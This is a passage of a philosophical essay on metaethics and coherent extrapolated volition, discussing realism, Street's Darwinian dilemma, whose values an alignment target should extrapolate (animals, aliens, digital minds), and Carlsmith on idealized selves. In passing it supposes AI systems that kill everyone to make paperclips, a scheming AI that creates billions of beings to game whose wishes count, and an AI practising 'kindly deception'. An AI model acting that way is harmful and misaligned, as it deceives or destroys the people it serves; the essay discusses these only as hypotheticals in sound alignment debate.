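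Jurjako makes a similar point about jokes. Hardly anyone thinks being funny is independent of what amuses people, but we can still be wrong about whether something is funny. If you misheard a heckler's question, you may laugh at an ambiguity in a politician's answer that was never there. Jurjako concludes that idealising is appropriate wherever a thing can seem different from how it is. He also cites surveys in which people treated some moral questions as objective and others as matters of opinion, which makes it harder for Enoch to claim that ordinary moral thought is realist throughout.

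Critics of Jurjako's book have questioned the comparison with colour. Tanyi argues that little of importance changes if colours turn out to depend on us, but that reasons might lose their authority if they did. Sun worries that talking about moral reasons may lose its point if we stop believing in independent moral facts. Jurjako answers that moral rules would still help social creatures like us live together, and he expects that most people would still find it reasonable to follow them. This answer is plausible for rules among neighbours, but it is less reassuring when we could destroy a galaxy's inhabitants without any risk to our own social life.

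Jurjako admits that people's desires vary more than their colour vision. Another difference matters more for the galaxy. We have a good idea why daylight is the right light for judging colours, since human eyes evolved to work in it, but nobody has found the equivalent of daylight for judging aliens. An observer who had lived among them for a century might see them best, or might have lost the ability to judge.

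Enoch's argument doesn't refute volitional theories, because a property can depend on our responses and we can still be wrong about it, as colours and jokes show. But volitional theorists have to explain why the improvements they choose, rather than others, determine value, and for improvements other than information they don't yet have an answer as simple as the realist's.

### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

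Even a fully informed and coherent person might want something appalling. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about those that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday, even though he knows the agony will hurt just as much as it would on any other day. If his reasons depend only on what he would want when informed and coherent, he seems to have no reason to avoid the agony, which Parfit thought absurd.

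The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, describes her two interpretations of the case. In one, the man starts to mind the pain at midnight, when Tuesday begins. It is then almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. His earlier selves would have to plot against his Tuesday self, who would try to escape the operation they had booked for him.

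On Street's other interpretation, the man, whom she calls Indy, is just as indifferent on Tuesday itself. He feels the pain but is detached from it, like a monk walking on hot coals. Described this way, he no longer seems so irrational. But the post argues that this is because he no longer suffers as other people do. If you locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out it was Tuesday by noticing he had stopped minding pain.

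The post isolates the strange preference by giving Indy a choice. A machine will make him suffer either intensely on Tuesday or moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, it will also make him believe it is Wednesday, so that his detachment can't protect him. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he doesn't, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

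This is a strong reply to Street's attempt to make the man intelligible, and it also bears on the aliens. Once we learn how Indy's mind works, we sympathise with him because he avoids suffering, as we do, so he is like the aliens who turn out to love and grieve. A man who would really choose the agony is more like an alien with a new basic value, and describing him in more detail doesn't make his preference attractive.

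### The coherent sadist

The other standard example, which is more disturbing, is an imagined Caligula who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun, and whose judgements are perfectly coherent. On Street's constructivism, a person's reasons follow from her own judgements about reasons, together with the facts. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains this with two cases. If you judge that you must get to Rome immediately, and flying is the only way, you have a reason to fly even if you haven't realised it. If you judge that you should eat a bowl of chili, but it contains nuts that could kill you, your more deeply held judgement that you should live a long life overrides the first. None of Caligula's judgements, however deep, counts against torture, so on this theory he has reason to torture, and Street accepts this conclusion.

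Some philosophers hope to avoid this problem by showing that no one can be both immoral and coherent. In *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, Sobel (2016) disputes Julia Markovits's claim that immoral action always involves some incoherence. If she is right, Caligula must be making a mistake by his own standards. But it is hard to see what the mistake would be, since he may know precisely what his victims feel and hold no principle that condemns what he does to them.

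Yudkowsky doesn't need to find one. Torture is wrong by our fixed function, whatever Caligula would come to value. The same goes for Parfit's man. An ideal adviser who shared his indifference would tell him to choose the agony on Tuesday, but we can still say the agony is bad, because our function gives weight to his pain.

This is better than having to say that the torture is right, but it won't satisfy a realist. On Yudkowsky's view, Caligula is evil and we have every reason to stop him, but he need not have overlooked anything, and neither need the paperclip maximizer. Realists believe that Caligula also fails to see a reason that applies to him. They may be unable to make him see it, so the disagreement doesn't affect how we should deal with him. Still, people who feel certain that he is missing something have some reason to prefer realism.

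Incoherent judgements also pose a problem for Street's theory. Suppose you judge that you ought to have the soup for lunch and that you ought to have the salad, but you know you can't have both. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that on her view neither counts as a genuine judgement, so you have no reason to choose either dish, even though both are nice and nourishing. Someone might be similarly divided about whether to preserve the alien galaxy or mine it. It would be strange if his confusion deprived him of any reason to preserve it. Extrapolation could help, because more thought might resolve the conflict, but a realist can say that the aliens give him a reason whether or not he resolves it.

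### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Realists have to explain how human minds became good at detecting independent values. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that they can't explain this. She starts by claiming that evolution has had a tremendous influence on what people value. For example, parents who felt strongly that they should look after their children tended to leave more descendants, and we have inherited the feeling. She then asks how this influence relates to the independent truths realists believe in.

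If there is no relation, evolution pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they had ended up close to it. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course. Reflection can't easily correct our values, because we have to assess each one using others that evolution has also influenced.

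Suppose instead that evolution led us towards the truth. The natural explanation is that our ancestors survived better if they could tell what was really valuable, just as they survived better if they could see cliffs. But this is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. Parents who judge that they should feed their children are more likely to feed them, and the children are more likely to survive, whether or not the judgement is true. We don't need to mention independent values to explain why people came to make this judgement.

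Street thinks antirealists avoid the dilemma. If what is valuable depends on our attitudes, evolution helped determine what is valuable by shaping those attitudes, so there is no coincidence to explain. Extrapolated volition has the same advantage. Street's argument is a much more careful version of Yudkowsky's question about why evolution would have made us care about invisible tags.

One realist reply is that evolution made us sensitive to moral facts. Artiga (2015) defends this idea in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. *Reason monolithism* (2023) finds that T. M. Scanlon's "relaxed" realism, which does not require our attitudes to track the truth in this way, escapes Street's version of the dilemma but faces another.

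Some realists, including Enoch, offer a third explanation of why our values might be roughly correct. If survival is generally good, and evolution gave us values that help us survive, then many of our values will favor good things even though nobody detected their goodness. Street's supporters object that this explanation assumes that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in question. Realists can answer that we can't check any of our faculties without relying on some of the beliefs they give us, as when we use our eyes to study how eyes work.

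Pain may be the realist's best example. Many realists claim only that its badness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about whether pain is bad. On their view, the badness can still depend on how the pain feels to the creature in pain. This makes our knowledge of the badness less mysterious, since we learn what pain is like by having it. The view would also let realists say that suffering in the alien galaxy is bad even if no human would ever come to care.

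These replies work best for things that resemble what our ancestors needed to care about. If the aliens feel pain, or try to stay alive, a realist can extend to them what we know from our own case. If their lives center on something for which humans have no concept, it is much less clear why evolved minds would detect its value. Realists can point out that evolution didn't equip us to understand atoms either, but we came to understand them by reasoning from what we could see. However, physicists can test their conclusions by experiment, and nobody knows how to do the same for the value of an alien life.

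Extrapolated volition doesn't have this problem, but it makes value depend on the accidents of our evolution. Darwin suggested that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, sisters would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Such creatures might reflect for a million years and still think so, and on Yudkowsky's theory they would not be mistaken about what their own word "duty" refers to. A realist can say that they would be wrong about duty, but if Street is right, the realist has no good way of ruling out that we are the ones who are wrong.

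## The view that other beings have claims of their own, whatever we would come to value

Realists and volitional theorists argue about where the alien galaxy gets its value, but we can also start with the creatures who live there. If humans blew up their planet, these creatures would have a grievance, and it seems they would have it even if no human could ever have come to care about them. Under extrapolated volition, however, they count only if improved humans would care about them, and only as much as those humans would care. The same goes for animals on Earth and for any artificial minds that can feel.

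People who object to this may think the theory gives the wrong reason for protecting the aliens, or they may fear that it won't protect them at all. Imagine a man who never hits his dog because his daughter is fond of it. The dog is safe for now, but the man isn't acting out of concern for the dog, and it may get hurt if his daughter loses interest in it.

A volitional theorist can answer the complaint about the wrong reason as she answered the Euthyphro question, by saying that the aliens' own pain and wishes make it wrong to blow up the planet. The function that "right" refers to might even include a principle that other beings have claims on us whatever we feel about them. But unlike a robust realist, she can't say that the aliens would still have claims if our function, fully worked out, gave them none.

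The fear of a wrong result doesn't depend on realism. Any proposal to act on what humans would come to want, such as CEV, raises that fear, because nobody knows in advance what they would want.

### Why extrapolate only living humans?

CEV's extrapolation base, the set of minds the AI starts from, is all humans alive at the time, so it excludes chimpanzees. If nearly everyone would decide after long thought that chimpanzees should help determine the Earth's future, they can gain that role later through human volitions.

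Yudkowsky gives several reasons for leaving other mammals out of the extrapolation base in the Arbital entry on CEV. We could be wrong to think that they matter in a way that justifies including them, and building them into the base would make that mistake hard to undo. If we are wrong to leave them out, and would predictably change our minds, the extrapolation will correct the mistake. Caring about animals' welfare also doesn't commit us to doing what extrapolated animals would want, which might be very strange. He imagines them outvoting the humans and choosing a world where they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals.

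Yudkowsky notes that programmers could use both of these arguments to justify extrapolating only themselves, since giving other people a say might be wrong and those people's extrapolated wishes might contain something horrible. So he puts particular weight on a further argument, about avoiding conflict. Some people want the AI to protect animals from the start and others don't, and the programmers have no special reason to side with either group. If everybody alive gets an equal share of influence, animal lovers can use theirs on behalf of animals. Yudkowsky considers this a Schelling point, an arrangement that people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out from the alternatives. Chimpanzees don't fund the project, allow it to go ahead, or get angry with people who try to take over the world, so their agreement isn't needed.

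The same reasoning excludes the dead and any aliens elsewhere in the universe. Yudkowsky gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who is dead and cannot rebuke us. But babies and members of uncontacted tribes have no power over the project either, and Yudkowsky includes them. He thinks it would be more of a "jerk thing to do" to ignore them than to ignore the dead. They will be present in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. Chimpanzees will be present in that future too, and someone who cares about them could easily think it jerkish to ignore them. Of the reasons for including babies, only their relatives' possible offence and the simplicity of the boundary clearly distinguish them from chimpanzees.

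Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has more bluntly defended a base limited to humans. He thinks people who want to include animals are confusing morality with game theory. In his view, a place in the base depends on whom you must coordinate with to get the system built and has nothing to do with moral status. One participant in that discussion replied that if this were the test, heads of state and the staff of AI companies would get far more than an equal share.

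A commenter on the Arbital entry also doubts that equal shares for living people are such an obvious choice. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, someone old-fashioned might include every human who has ever lived, and someone with many children might include future generations. The commenter adds that taking influence away from researchers, investors and regulators does not fit the aim of giving nobody a motive to fight. Habryka replies that complicated bargains tend to collapse, and that a race to build the AI first would be much worse than a slightly unfair division.

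Equal shares for everyone alive might well be a wise truce, but a truce reflects who is able to start a fight. Chimpanzees could have claims on us even though they can't start one.

### Extrapolating every sentient being

Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, wants to include every being that can have good or bad experiences. He calls his proposal Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, and its goal is roughly this:

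The AI should bring about what all sentient beings it could affect, present and future, would agree they want if they could think for much longer and in better conditions.

Moret asks us to imagine two narrower versions of CEV, one that extrapolates only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI and one that extrapolates only men. Hardly anyone would accept the first version just because the executive might, after long thought, care about everybody equally. If he didn't, nobody else would have any protection. Moret thinks we should be wary of extrapolating only humans for the same reason.

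He expects animals to do worse under an AI that extrapolates only human volitions than women would under one that extrapolates only men's. People tend to care most about those who are close to them and resemble them, and factory farming shows what they will do to animals for a small gain in pleasure. If men had kept women in similar conditions and killed almost all of them before adulthood, we would have more reason to fear an AI that extrapolated only men's volitions.

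The stakes could also be enormous. Humans who loved nature might spread wildlife, and its suffering, to other planets. Humans might run detailed simulations of animals or people for research or entertainment. Digital minds would be easy to copy, and observers might not be sure whether those minds were suffering. Moret therefore thinks even a modest chance of human indifference is a strong reason to include the possible victims in the base.

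Moret also draws the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky's argument that we might be wrong about mammals. If there is a real chance that a creature can suffer, Moret says, leaving it out might harm it, so uncertainty is a reason to include it. Leaving out a creature that suffers may deprive it of protection, while including something that feels nothing takes influence away from those who do feel, and either mistake could be hard to undo.

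Future beings are harder to include. Suppose the AI tried to satisfy all the beings who would exist after it acted. If 10 billion beings exist now, it could create another 990 billion that want only to look at a blue square. It could then satisfy 99% of all beings by showing them blue squares and ignoring everyone else. Moret avoids this by having the AI consult only the beings who exist at the time, adding new ones as they come into existence. Those already in the base would know that newcomers would share their influence, and he expects them to choose carefully. This protects the base from a scheming AI, but less so from a majority within it that wants to multiply its own kind.

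One reader complained that Moret had assumed that non-humans matter independently of human values. Moret replied that he had written for people who already thought that all sentient beings deserve moral consideration. He also says in the paper that he is proposing a goal for an AI, not a theory of what goodness is, so a volitional theorist could support his proposal if her function gave weight to animals. The analogy with the chief executive is a good argument that a human-only procedure might give the wrong result, but it doesn't settle whether the theory is mistaken about why animals should count.

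### Hostile wishes, and hardly any wishes

The analogy works best when the beings left out of the base have reasonable views about the future, as women obviously do. It works less well for wolves, which want to hunt deer. Moret replies that his base would include the deer as well, and that the wish to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest wish any creature can have, so the deer's wishes would outweigh the wolves'.

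This depends on the victims being numerous enough or suffering enough. Suppose a trillion aliens would still mildly prefer, after all their reflection, that humans did not exist, and would be content to remove us painlessly in our sleep. Give each alien's preference a strength of 0.01, and give each of 8 billion humans a preference of strength 1 for staying alive. If the AI simply adds them up, the aliens win:

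Aliens: 1,000,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 10 billion

Humans: 8,000,000,000 × 1 = 8 billion

CEV has a rule that strong opposition can block a plan, and this rule would save the humans. But that protection comes from how the AI combines wishes, and the larger base put the humans in danger.

In an online discussion, Moret has also pointed out that the AI would follow what creatures would want after reflection, not what they want now. Perhaps wolves who thought it over would give up hunting. This is harder to say of parasitic wasps, whose young eat caterpillars alive. If extrapolation only makes a wasp better informed and more intelligent, the wasp may understand what happens to the caterpillar and still not mind. If extrapolation also makes the wasp compassionate, it is hard to see what in the wasp would justify that change. In the case of Fred and Steve, the AI could set aside Fred's hatred because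 Fred himself wished to be free of it, but a wasp presumably has no wishes about what kind of wasp to be.

Squirrels raise the same problem in a milder form. Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated volition would look like. He adds that humans can't work out their own either, and that extrapolation would give squirrels the abilities they lack. But humans have some standards to start from. Fred, for example, has a view, however crude, about what would make him wiser. Somebody else must decide which changes to a squirrel count as improvements, and different decisions would produce enhanced squirrels with different plans for the universe.

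We know much more about squirrels' present wants. They want food and warmth, and they don't want to burn. This is enough to give a squirrel a claim against anyone who would set fire to it, and we can know that without extrapolating its volition. Much of what Moret fears is suffering on a vast scale, and a rule that directly protected the welfare of sentient beings would guard against that without giving wasps a say in the future.

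The creatures of thin gas that Ruth had to judge differ from the squirrel. They have maintained their pattern for a million years and may have firm views about how it should continue, so protecting them from pain would not be enough. A participant in the discussion with Habryka suggested giving a share to any beings who could have joined the Federation in *Star Trek*, a rough test that fits this distinction.

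Moret isn't sure anyone should try to carry out his proposal. An AI built to value digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering. An attempt to include animals might also provoke a backlash that left them worse off than CEV would have.

### Do we need to extrapolate them in order to respect them?

In 2023 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, posted an essay arguing that a powerful AI would not have cosmopolitan values by default. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with him on the narrower question of whether such an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all. Much of their exchange was about how humans treat weaker creatures.

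Christiano thinks people care a little about weak beings getting what those beings want. In his view, someone who cares about cows cares, at least slightly, about the actual cows and their wishes, and would not be satisfied if improved cow-like things replaced them. Soares doubts that this describes people very well. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if he could use the money to help the fish grow up and learn the meaning of friendship. He suspects that humans who met a young alien civilisation would also want to teach it about friendship, and would not just do as it asked.

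Soares also thinks that granting wishes can ruin the person who makes them. Teenagers often have foolish philosophies, and some would commit themselves to one forever if they had the power. A creature might agree to every step of a long series of changes and end up in a state it would have hated at the start. If we aim to satisfy a baby's preferences, it is unclear what we should do, since the baby may have none about whether to grow up. Soares concludes that people trying to help very alien minds would find it hard to do so well without something like extrapolated volition.

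Christiano replies that ordinary kindness has simpler safeguards. If the creatures really dislike our way of helping them, we should try another. Respecting someone usually includes respecting their independence, and he sees no need to invoke extrapolated volition to avoid doing something they would consider as bad as death. Another commenter points out that someone afraid of spoiling the aliens' lives could leave them alone.

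Both men seem right, but about different tasks. We don't need a theory of the gas creatures' deepest wishes to see that they object to a mining company. But if they asked us for a machine that could rewrite their minds, we would need to think much harder about what they would want if they understood it. Leaving them alone can also be harmful, because they might be about to destroy themselves by accident.

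Habryka agreed that people now give some special consideration to whatever beings happen to exist, but he didn't expect this to survive long reflection, because those beings are a tiny, accidental sample of all possible minds. A person who thought about this for long enough might prefer to spend the universe's resources on better minds that don't exist yet. Habryka expected that he would probably come to prefer this himself. He also suspected that concepts such as "agent", "existing" and "preferences" would turn out to be confused.

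Christiano noticed that the argument had shifted from a claim about AI to a prediction about what humans would want if they thought for a very long time and became more like the people they wish they were. He doesn't believe that humans would lose 99% of their kindness towards existing beings through this process, and he thinks most people would doubt it too. Habryka answered that the process need not seem horrible to those going through it. He has seen people reason themselves into the view that only pleasure matters, and their reasoning horrified him but not them.

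So the disagreement is largely about what humans would value on reflection, and it matters a great deal for the aliens. Suppose improved humans would judge the galaxy to be worth 100, and could replace its inhabitants with other creatures whose lives would be worth 110. If they cared only about the amount of value, they would make the exchange, which would increase cosmopolitan value but kill the inhabitants. If they also cared about existing creatures getting what they want, the inhabitants' refusal would count against the exchange and probably prevent it.

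This makes the fear of a wrong result more serious. The usual worry is that people will stay too selfish to care about aliens, but they might also come to care about value so impersonally that no particular alien would be safe. The exchange contains no real evidence about which is more likely. One commenter felt a duty to respect the "artistic intent" of bacterial genomes, while another wished chickens well but would not mind a future without any.

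### Leaving the paperclips alone

A person can respect someone's way of life without finding anything valuable in it. Carlsmith develops this idea in *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer). He thinks being nice involves responding directly to what other agents want. If some aliens don't want us to kill them, that is itself a reason not to, whatever we think of their civilisation. He stops short of preference utilitarianism, the view that we should just satisfy everyone's preferences as much as possible, partly because it would give weight to sadists' wishes.

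Carlsmith's main example is a group of humans who like paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they spend nearly all their own money on paperclips, which they keep in neat stacks in their back gardens. Most people would see no reason to stop them and would treat the hobby as their own business, like collecting stamps or listening to noise music. Carlsmith contrasts these people with an AI that also wants paperclips, but breaks into other people's houses, kills everyone and uses their atoms to make paperclips.

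He then supposes that the collectors work hard, trade honestly and grow rich, until most of the future's resources go into paperclips. Everyone else still lives in safety and comfort. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, and would much rather the galaxies went to joy, beauty and love. But he denies that it would be an attack. He thinks it would be more like losing a race to settle empty land, and would not justify the violence we might use against an invader.

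Tolerance of this kind does not extend to torturing children or digital minds, even on one's own property. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, aliens eat their own conscious, suffering children, and Carlsmith agrees that preventing such things can justify crossing a boundary. But he thinks that if a human woke up among peaceful aliens who did not suffer and made nothing but paperclips, the human should mostly leave them alone, even if he could take over.

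This view would protect the gas creatures. Humans would only have to see that the creatures lived peacefully and wanted to go on living. They wouldn't have to decide whether the pattern was worth as much as a human family, which Ruth couldn't do. Carlsmith is inclined to extend some of this respect even to agents that may not be conscious, since aliens with a different idea of consciousness might decide that humans lacked whatever the aliens considered important.

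Carlsmith also questions limiting the extrapolation base to humanity. If people already share the world with artificial minds that matter morally, he thinks those minds should plausibly be included. Excluding them because their values differ from ours and would make the future worse by our standards would also be a reason to exclude many humans, and a programmer who followed this reasoning far enough would extrapolate only himself. Yudkowsky gives fairness and not being a jerk as reasons for including the rest of humanity, and Carlsmith sees no good reason to apply these to only one species.

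Carlsmith says that drawing the lines will probably require some specifically human values, and he doesn't claim that these norms are independent of human values. If Habryka is right about reflection, improved humans might abandon the norms, and someone who wanted to keep them regardless would have to limit what extrapolated volition could decide.

*Position* (2026), a paper about aligning AI with human aspirations, proposes a limit of this kind. It criticises CEV for being "volitional all the way down" and argues for a minimum standard, or floor, of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. If an AI concluded that idealised humans would endorse a kindly deception, CEV would have it deceive people, but the floor would forbid this. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also departs from CEV. It doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent end point, and it accepts that many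 people and organisations will go on pursuing different human-directed goals. Strange beings would still depend on some of those people caring about them.

A floor would suit the aliens better if it included a rule against destroying peaceful civilisations. But *Position* defends its floor on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs what the floor provides in order to succeed, and humans who wanted the galaxy for its raw materials could do very well without such a rule. Anyone who wanted to add it would have to convince the humans writing the rules that the galaxy's inhabitants matter.

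## Which changes of mind count as better understanding, and whether they bind us now

To get those humans to protect the aliens, a campaigner has to change their minds. If she succeeds, she may have helped them understand the aliens better, or she may have worn them down with arguments and alien music until they would have agreed to anything. Every volitional theory needs a way to distinguish these cases.

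Carlsmith argued in a 2021 essay that nobody has drawn this distinction in a way that gives an improved self authority over us. He had been inclined to accept a volitional theory, but concluded that our hypothetical selves are at most advisers, and that what they would value binds us only if we choose to let it.

### Galaxy Joe and the novel

Joe Carlsmith thinks a person with full information would have to be something more like a god, though philosophers often write as if an ordinary person could have it and stay much the same. He therefore imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines, which are computing something that humans have no concept of. Galaxy Joe says warily that it is a bit like happiness, and mentions abstract jazz. When Joe asks if it is conscious, Galaxy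 Joe thinks the closest short answer is no.

Joe can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies, but Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Joe knows that he would agree if he went through the process that produced Galaxy Joe. But if the process had turned him into a paperclip maximizer, he would have agreed with the maximizer's values too. Under Yudkowsky's rule for the cheesecakes, Joe should be careful about acting on a value so remote from his own, but the rule doesn't settle whether Galaxy Joe is right.

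A more everyday case is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. You think of yourself as an altruist, but you learn that it would convert you too. Afterwards you would say it had shown you a better way to live, but now you would probably call it brainwashing. Carlsmith asks whether your improved self has read the book, and it is hard to see how someone with full information could have skipped it. He also imagines bliss machines that convince people who spend time in them that nothing else is as good. These machines affect the brain's reward system in much the same way as travel, good food and romance do.

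These cases would be easy if our values were written down somewhere. Carlsmith imagines a paperclip maximizer with a slot in its program that contains the instruction "maximize paperclips!" Its programmers could make it cleverer and better informed, then look in the slot to check that its goal hadn't changed. Humans have no such slot, only a jumble of desires, habits, feelings and principles that the process of improvement is supposed to make coherent. We can't require the process to leave our values alone, because according to the theory our values are whatever comes out of it.

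The usual examples make this easy to miss. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no feelings, built by mischievous aliens. If he knew, he would stop caring whether it was happy. Like Fred with his boxes, he only lacks a fact. Carlsmith lists seven other cases, and none is so simple. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows the money could save several lives, and he would give it away if he pictured those lives more vividly. Harriet enjoys the thought of a colleague failing and wishes she didn't. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco for her holidays, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York.

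Most of us think we know how these people should change. But Denny would presumably also want the piano more if he pictured himself playing it, so we have already taken a side when we tell him to picture the lives. Carlsmith suspects that volitional theories appeal to people partly because they think of Alfred, when the theories mostly have to deal with cases like Denny's.

### Three ways to choose the improvements

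A volitional theorist could look for improvements that are right for everybody, whatever their own attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate. If there are no independent values, someone who knows all the facts has nothing left to learn, and what she then values is up to her.

One worry is that this gives authority to minds that have very little to do with us. If we started with a dog called Fido and built a godlike mind that knew everything, hardly anyone would consult it about whether to put Fido down. Asking what an ant or a rock would want if it had full information would be stranger still. If the godlike mind has no authority over Fido, we need a reason to think that Galaxy Joe has authority over Joe.

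A more basic difficulty is that full information may not settle very much. Volitional theorists tend to agree with Hume that facts alone can't determine what to want for its own sake. A woman torn between loyalty to her family and devotion to her work may already know what she would give up with each choice. It isn't obvious why learning everything else about the universe would end the conflict.

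She could try to balance her principles against her particular judgements, but she would have to decide how much to trust a simple principle when it clashed with a strong feeling about a case. The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that we could borrow whatever standards of reasoning work in subjects with right answers, such as physics and mathematics. Simple theories have done well in physics, so perhaps we should favour them in ethics. But physicists favour simplicity because it has helped them find the truth, and someone who thinks there is no independent truth about value needs a different reason. That person also needs a reason to favour empathy, a vivid imagination and calmness. These may be excellent traits, but we are already making a value judgement when we count them as improvements. Enoch's challenge to non-realists, to explain why they consult improved people at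 all, is especially hard to answer here.

The obvious alternative is to let each person's present attitudes decide which changes count as better understanding, as Yudkowsky does when he has the AI extrapolate our wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". If Joe trusts calm reflection more than anger, his improved self reflects calmly. This approach is attractive because it doesn't impose anyone else's standards on him.

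However, people's attitudes to methods of reflection are as muddled as their other attitudes. Someone may want to become both more logical and more spontaneous, without a settled view of which matters more. A group that disagrees about how to vote can't settle the matter by voting, because it hasn't agreed how to hold the vote. Carlsmith doubts that most people are already following a definite plan for working out their values and only need time to finish, though defenders of the theory sometimes seem to assume this. If we asked a man to set up a parliament of his possible selves, the rules he chose might depend on the weather or what he had eaten for breakfast. Asking him in which weather he had been most himself might not help, because that answer could also depend on the weather.

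It is also unclear why attitudes about methods should override all the others. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer, and she wants not to want this. Most of us hope she loses the first desire, but that is because we dislike cruelty. A man could equally feel kindly towards foreigners and wish he were tougher, and if wishes about desires always take priority, his improved self is tougher.

People can also be wrong about methods of reflection, or at least they behave as if they can. Suppose you approve of a method, then discover that it would make you stop caring about your oldest friends. You might well decide that the method was flawed. But if your present approval of it settles what your values are, you can't count this change against it. Carlsmith also points out that some people would endorse terrible methods. They might shut off further inquiry while still badly misinformed, or choose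 to watch a hypnotic pattern of pixels. We want to tell them that they would choose differently if they were wiser.

This suggests letting a person's improved attitudes choose the method. But we need the method to find out what her improved attitudes are, so this is circular. We could instead require only that the person who comes out at the end be glad to have used the method. That is much too easy to satisfy. The reader of the novel is grateful, and so, no doubt, is the man who has taken the murder pill. If you had been brainwashed into loving paperclips, you would probably be grateful too, since the brainwashing led you to spend your life on paperclips.

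Perhaps we can start from present standards and add checks. Carlsmith considers the idea that his values are whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, provided they take no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. Wherever he stops, a longer process might have caught a mistake. In real life we always have to stop somewhere, and nobody minds, because we are only trying to do better than we would have done without thinking. But the theory's process is supposed to determine what is valuable, so it has to be one that nothing could correct.

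One reader of the essay suggested that we improve in small steps, approving each new step after taking the last. We would begin with obvious improvements, such as no longer having to fend off catastrophes and fight one another while we think. Carlsmith agreed that we could sensibly defer to people who had improved in this way. The reader also thought that even the simplest steps involved judgements of value, and that after a few of them we would face the hard questions about what counts as better. On this view, asking what an improved self would think is a good way to find out what is good, but the answer doesn't define what is good.

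### Agreement, vagueness and choice

Carlsmith considers two replies on behalf of the theory. The first is that all the sensible procedures might produce the same result. If so, it would hardly matter which one we picked, or that we couldn't justify the choice.

Agreement among the procedures would help a great deal, but it may not be quite enough. Carlsmith imagines an idea so seductive that every version of him succumbs to it on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. All the procedures would then agree, but we would still want to say that something had gone wrong. This is Chappell's worry again, and volitional theorists have no easy answer to it, though they might reasonably doubt that such an idea exists.

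The other reply is that a little vagueness does no harm, as with heaps of sand. Carlsmith's possible improved selves may never agree about the mirrored machines, but none of the plausible ones wants to spend his life eating bricks or torturing cats, so he would be making a mistake if he did. Perhaps any of these improved selves would also create a better world, by his present values, than he would without further thought.

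By this standard of agreement, destroying the alien galaxy counts as wrong if almost every plausible improved self would be appalled by it. The standard doesn't settle the question if half of them would come to love the galaxy and the other half would find it tedious.

Carlsmith accepts that both replies have some force, but he thinks the theory misdescribes what it is like to decide. On a crude version of the theory, a thing is good if you would believe it was good once you had full information. Suppose you now have full information and wonder whether pleasure is good. You ask what you would believe with full information, and since you already have it, you are asking what you do believe. But you haven't made up your mind, and to do that you have to work out whether pleasure is good, which is the question you started with. More facts won't help, so at some point you just have to form a view.

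Carlsmith concludes that we partly create ourselves by making choices that don't aim to match any standard, and that we do this throughout reflection, not just at the end. He thinks the view is closer to existentialism than its defenders usually admit. A friend of his was upset that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend doesn't have to obey Voldemort. Even if the friend would become that person under certain conditions, he still has to decide what to do about it.

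Carlsmith thinks our possible selves deserve some attention. He likes to imagine a ghostly copy of himself that has endless patience and can go anywhere in space and time. It is not much cleverer than he is, which makes it easier to trust. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines the ghost copying itself, experimenting with its own mind and building a whole civilisation. As the ghosts grow stranger, he still hopes they do well but becomes less sure that their values should guide him. He thinks that deciding whether they have gone astray is ultimately more like creating an answer than finding one.

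A reader objected that we can't choose among these ghosts from an infinite distance, because we are not that separate from them. The man who rejects Voldemort has also been shaped by his upbringing and by the books he happened to read. This doesn't show that he is wrong to reject Voldemort, but it makes the choice look less like an escape from the problem. It is also a problem if such choices can't be mistaken, because someone who refuses out of laziness to hear about the aliens and then decides that they don't matter seems to be making a mistake, and not just about how to get what he already wants. Carlsmith is drawn to this thought. He would also like to say that such choices aren't arbitrary, but he admits that he has no worked-out account of how that could be.

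According to another comment on the essay, one argument for always deferring to reflection works only for people with no firm convictions. The argument is that if all the procedures agree, you gain by following them, and if they don't, no outcome is better than any other, so you have nothing to lose. But someone passionately devoted to puppies could lose a great deal by handing the decision to Galaxy Joe.

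### Predicted wisdom and predicted corruption

Even if we could predict our future values with confidence, it would still be unclear what we should do about them now. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. According to one theory of rationality, he should give equal weight to all his present and future desires, so he should hesitate before signing a radical petition that might embarrass his more conservative middle-aged self.

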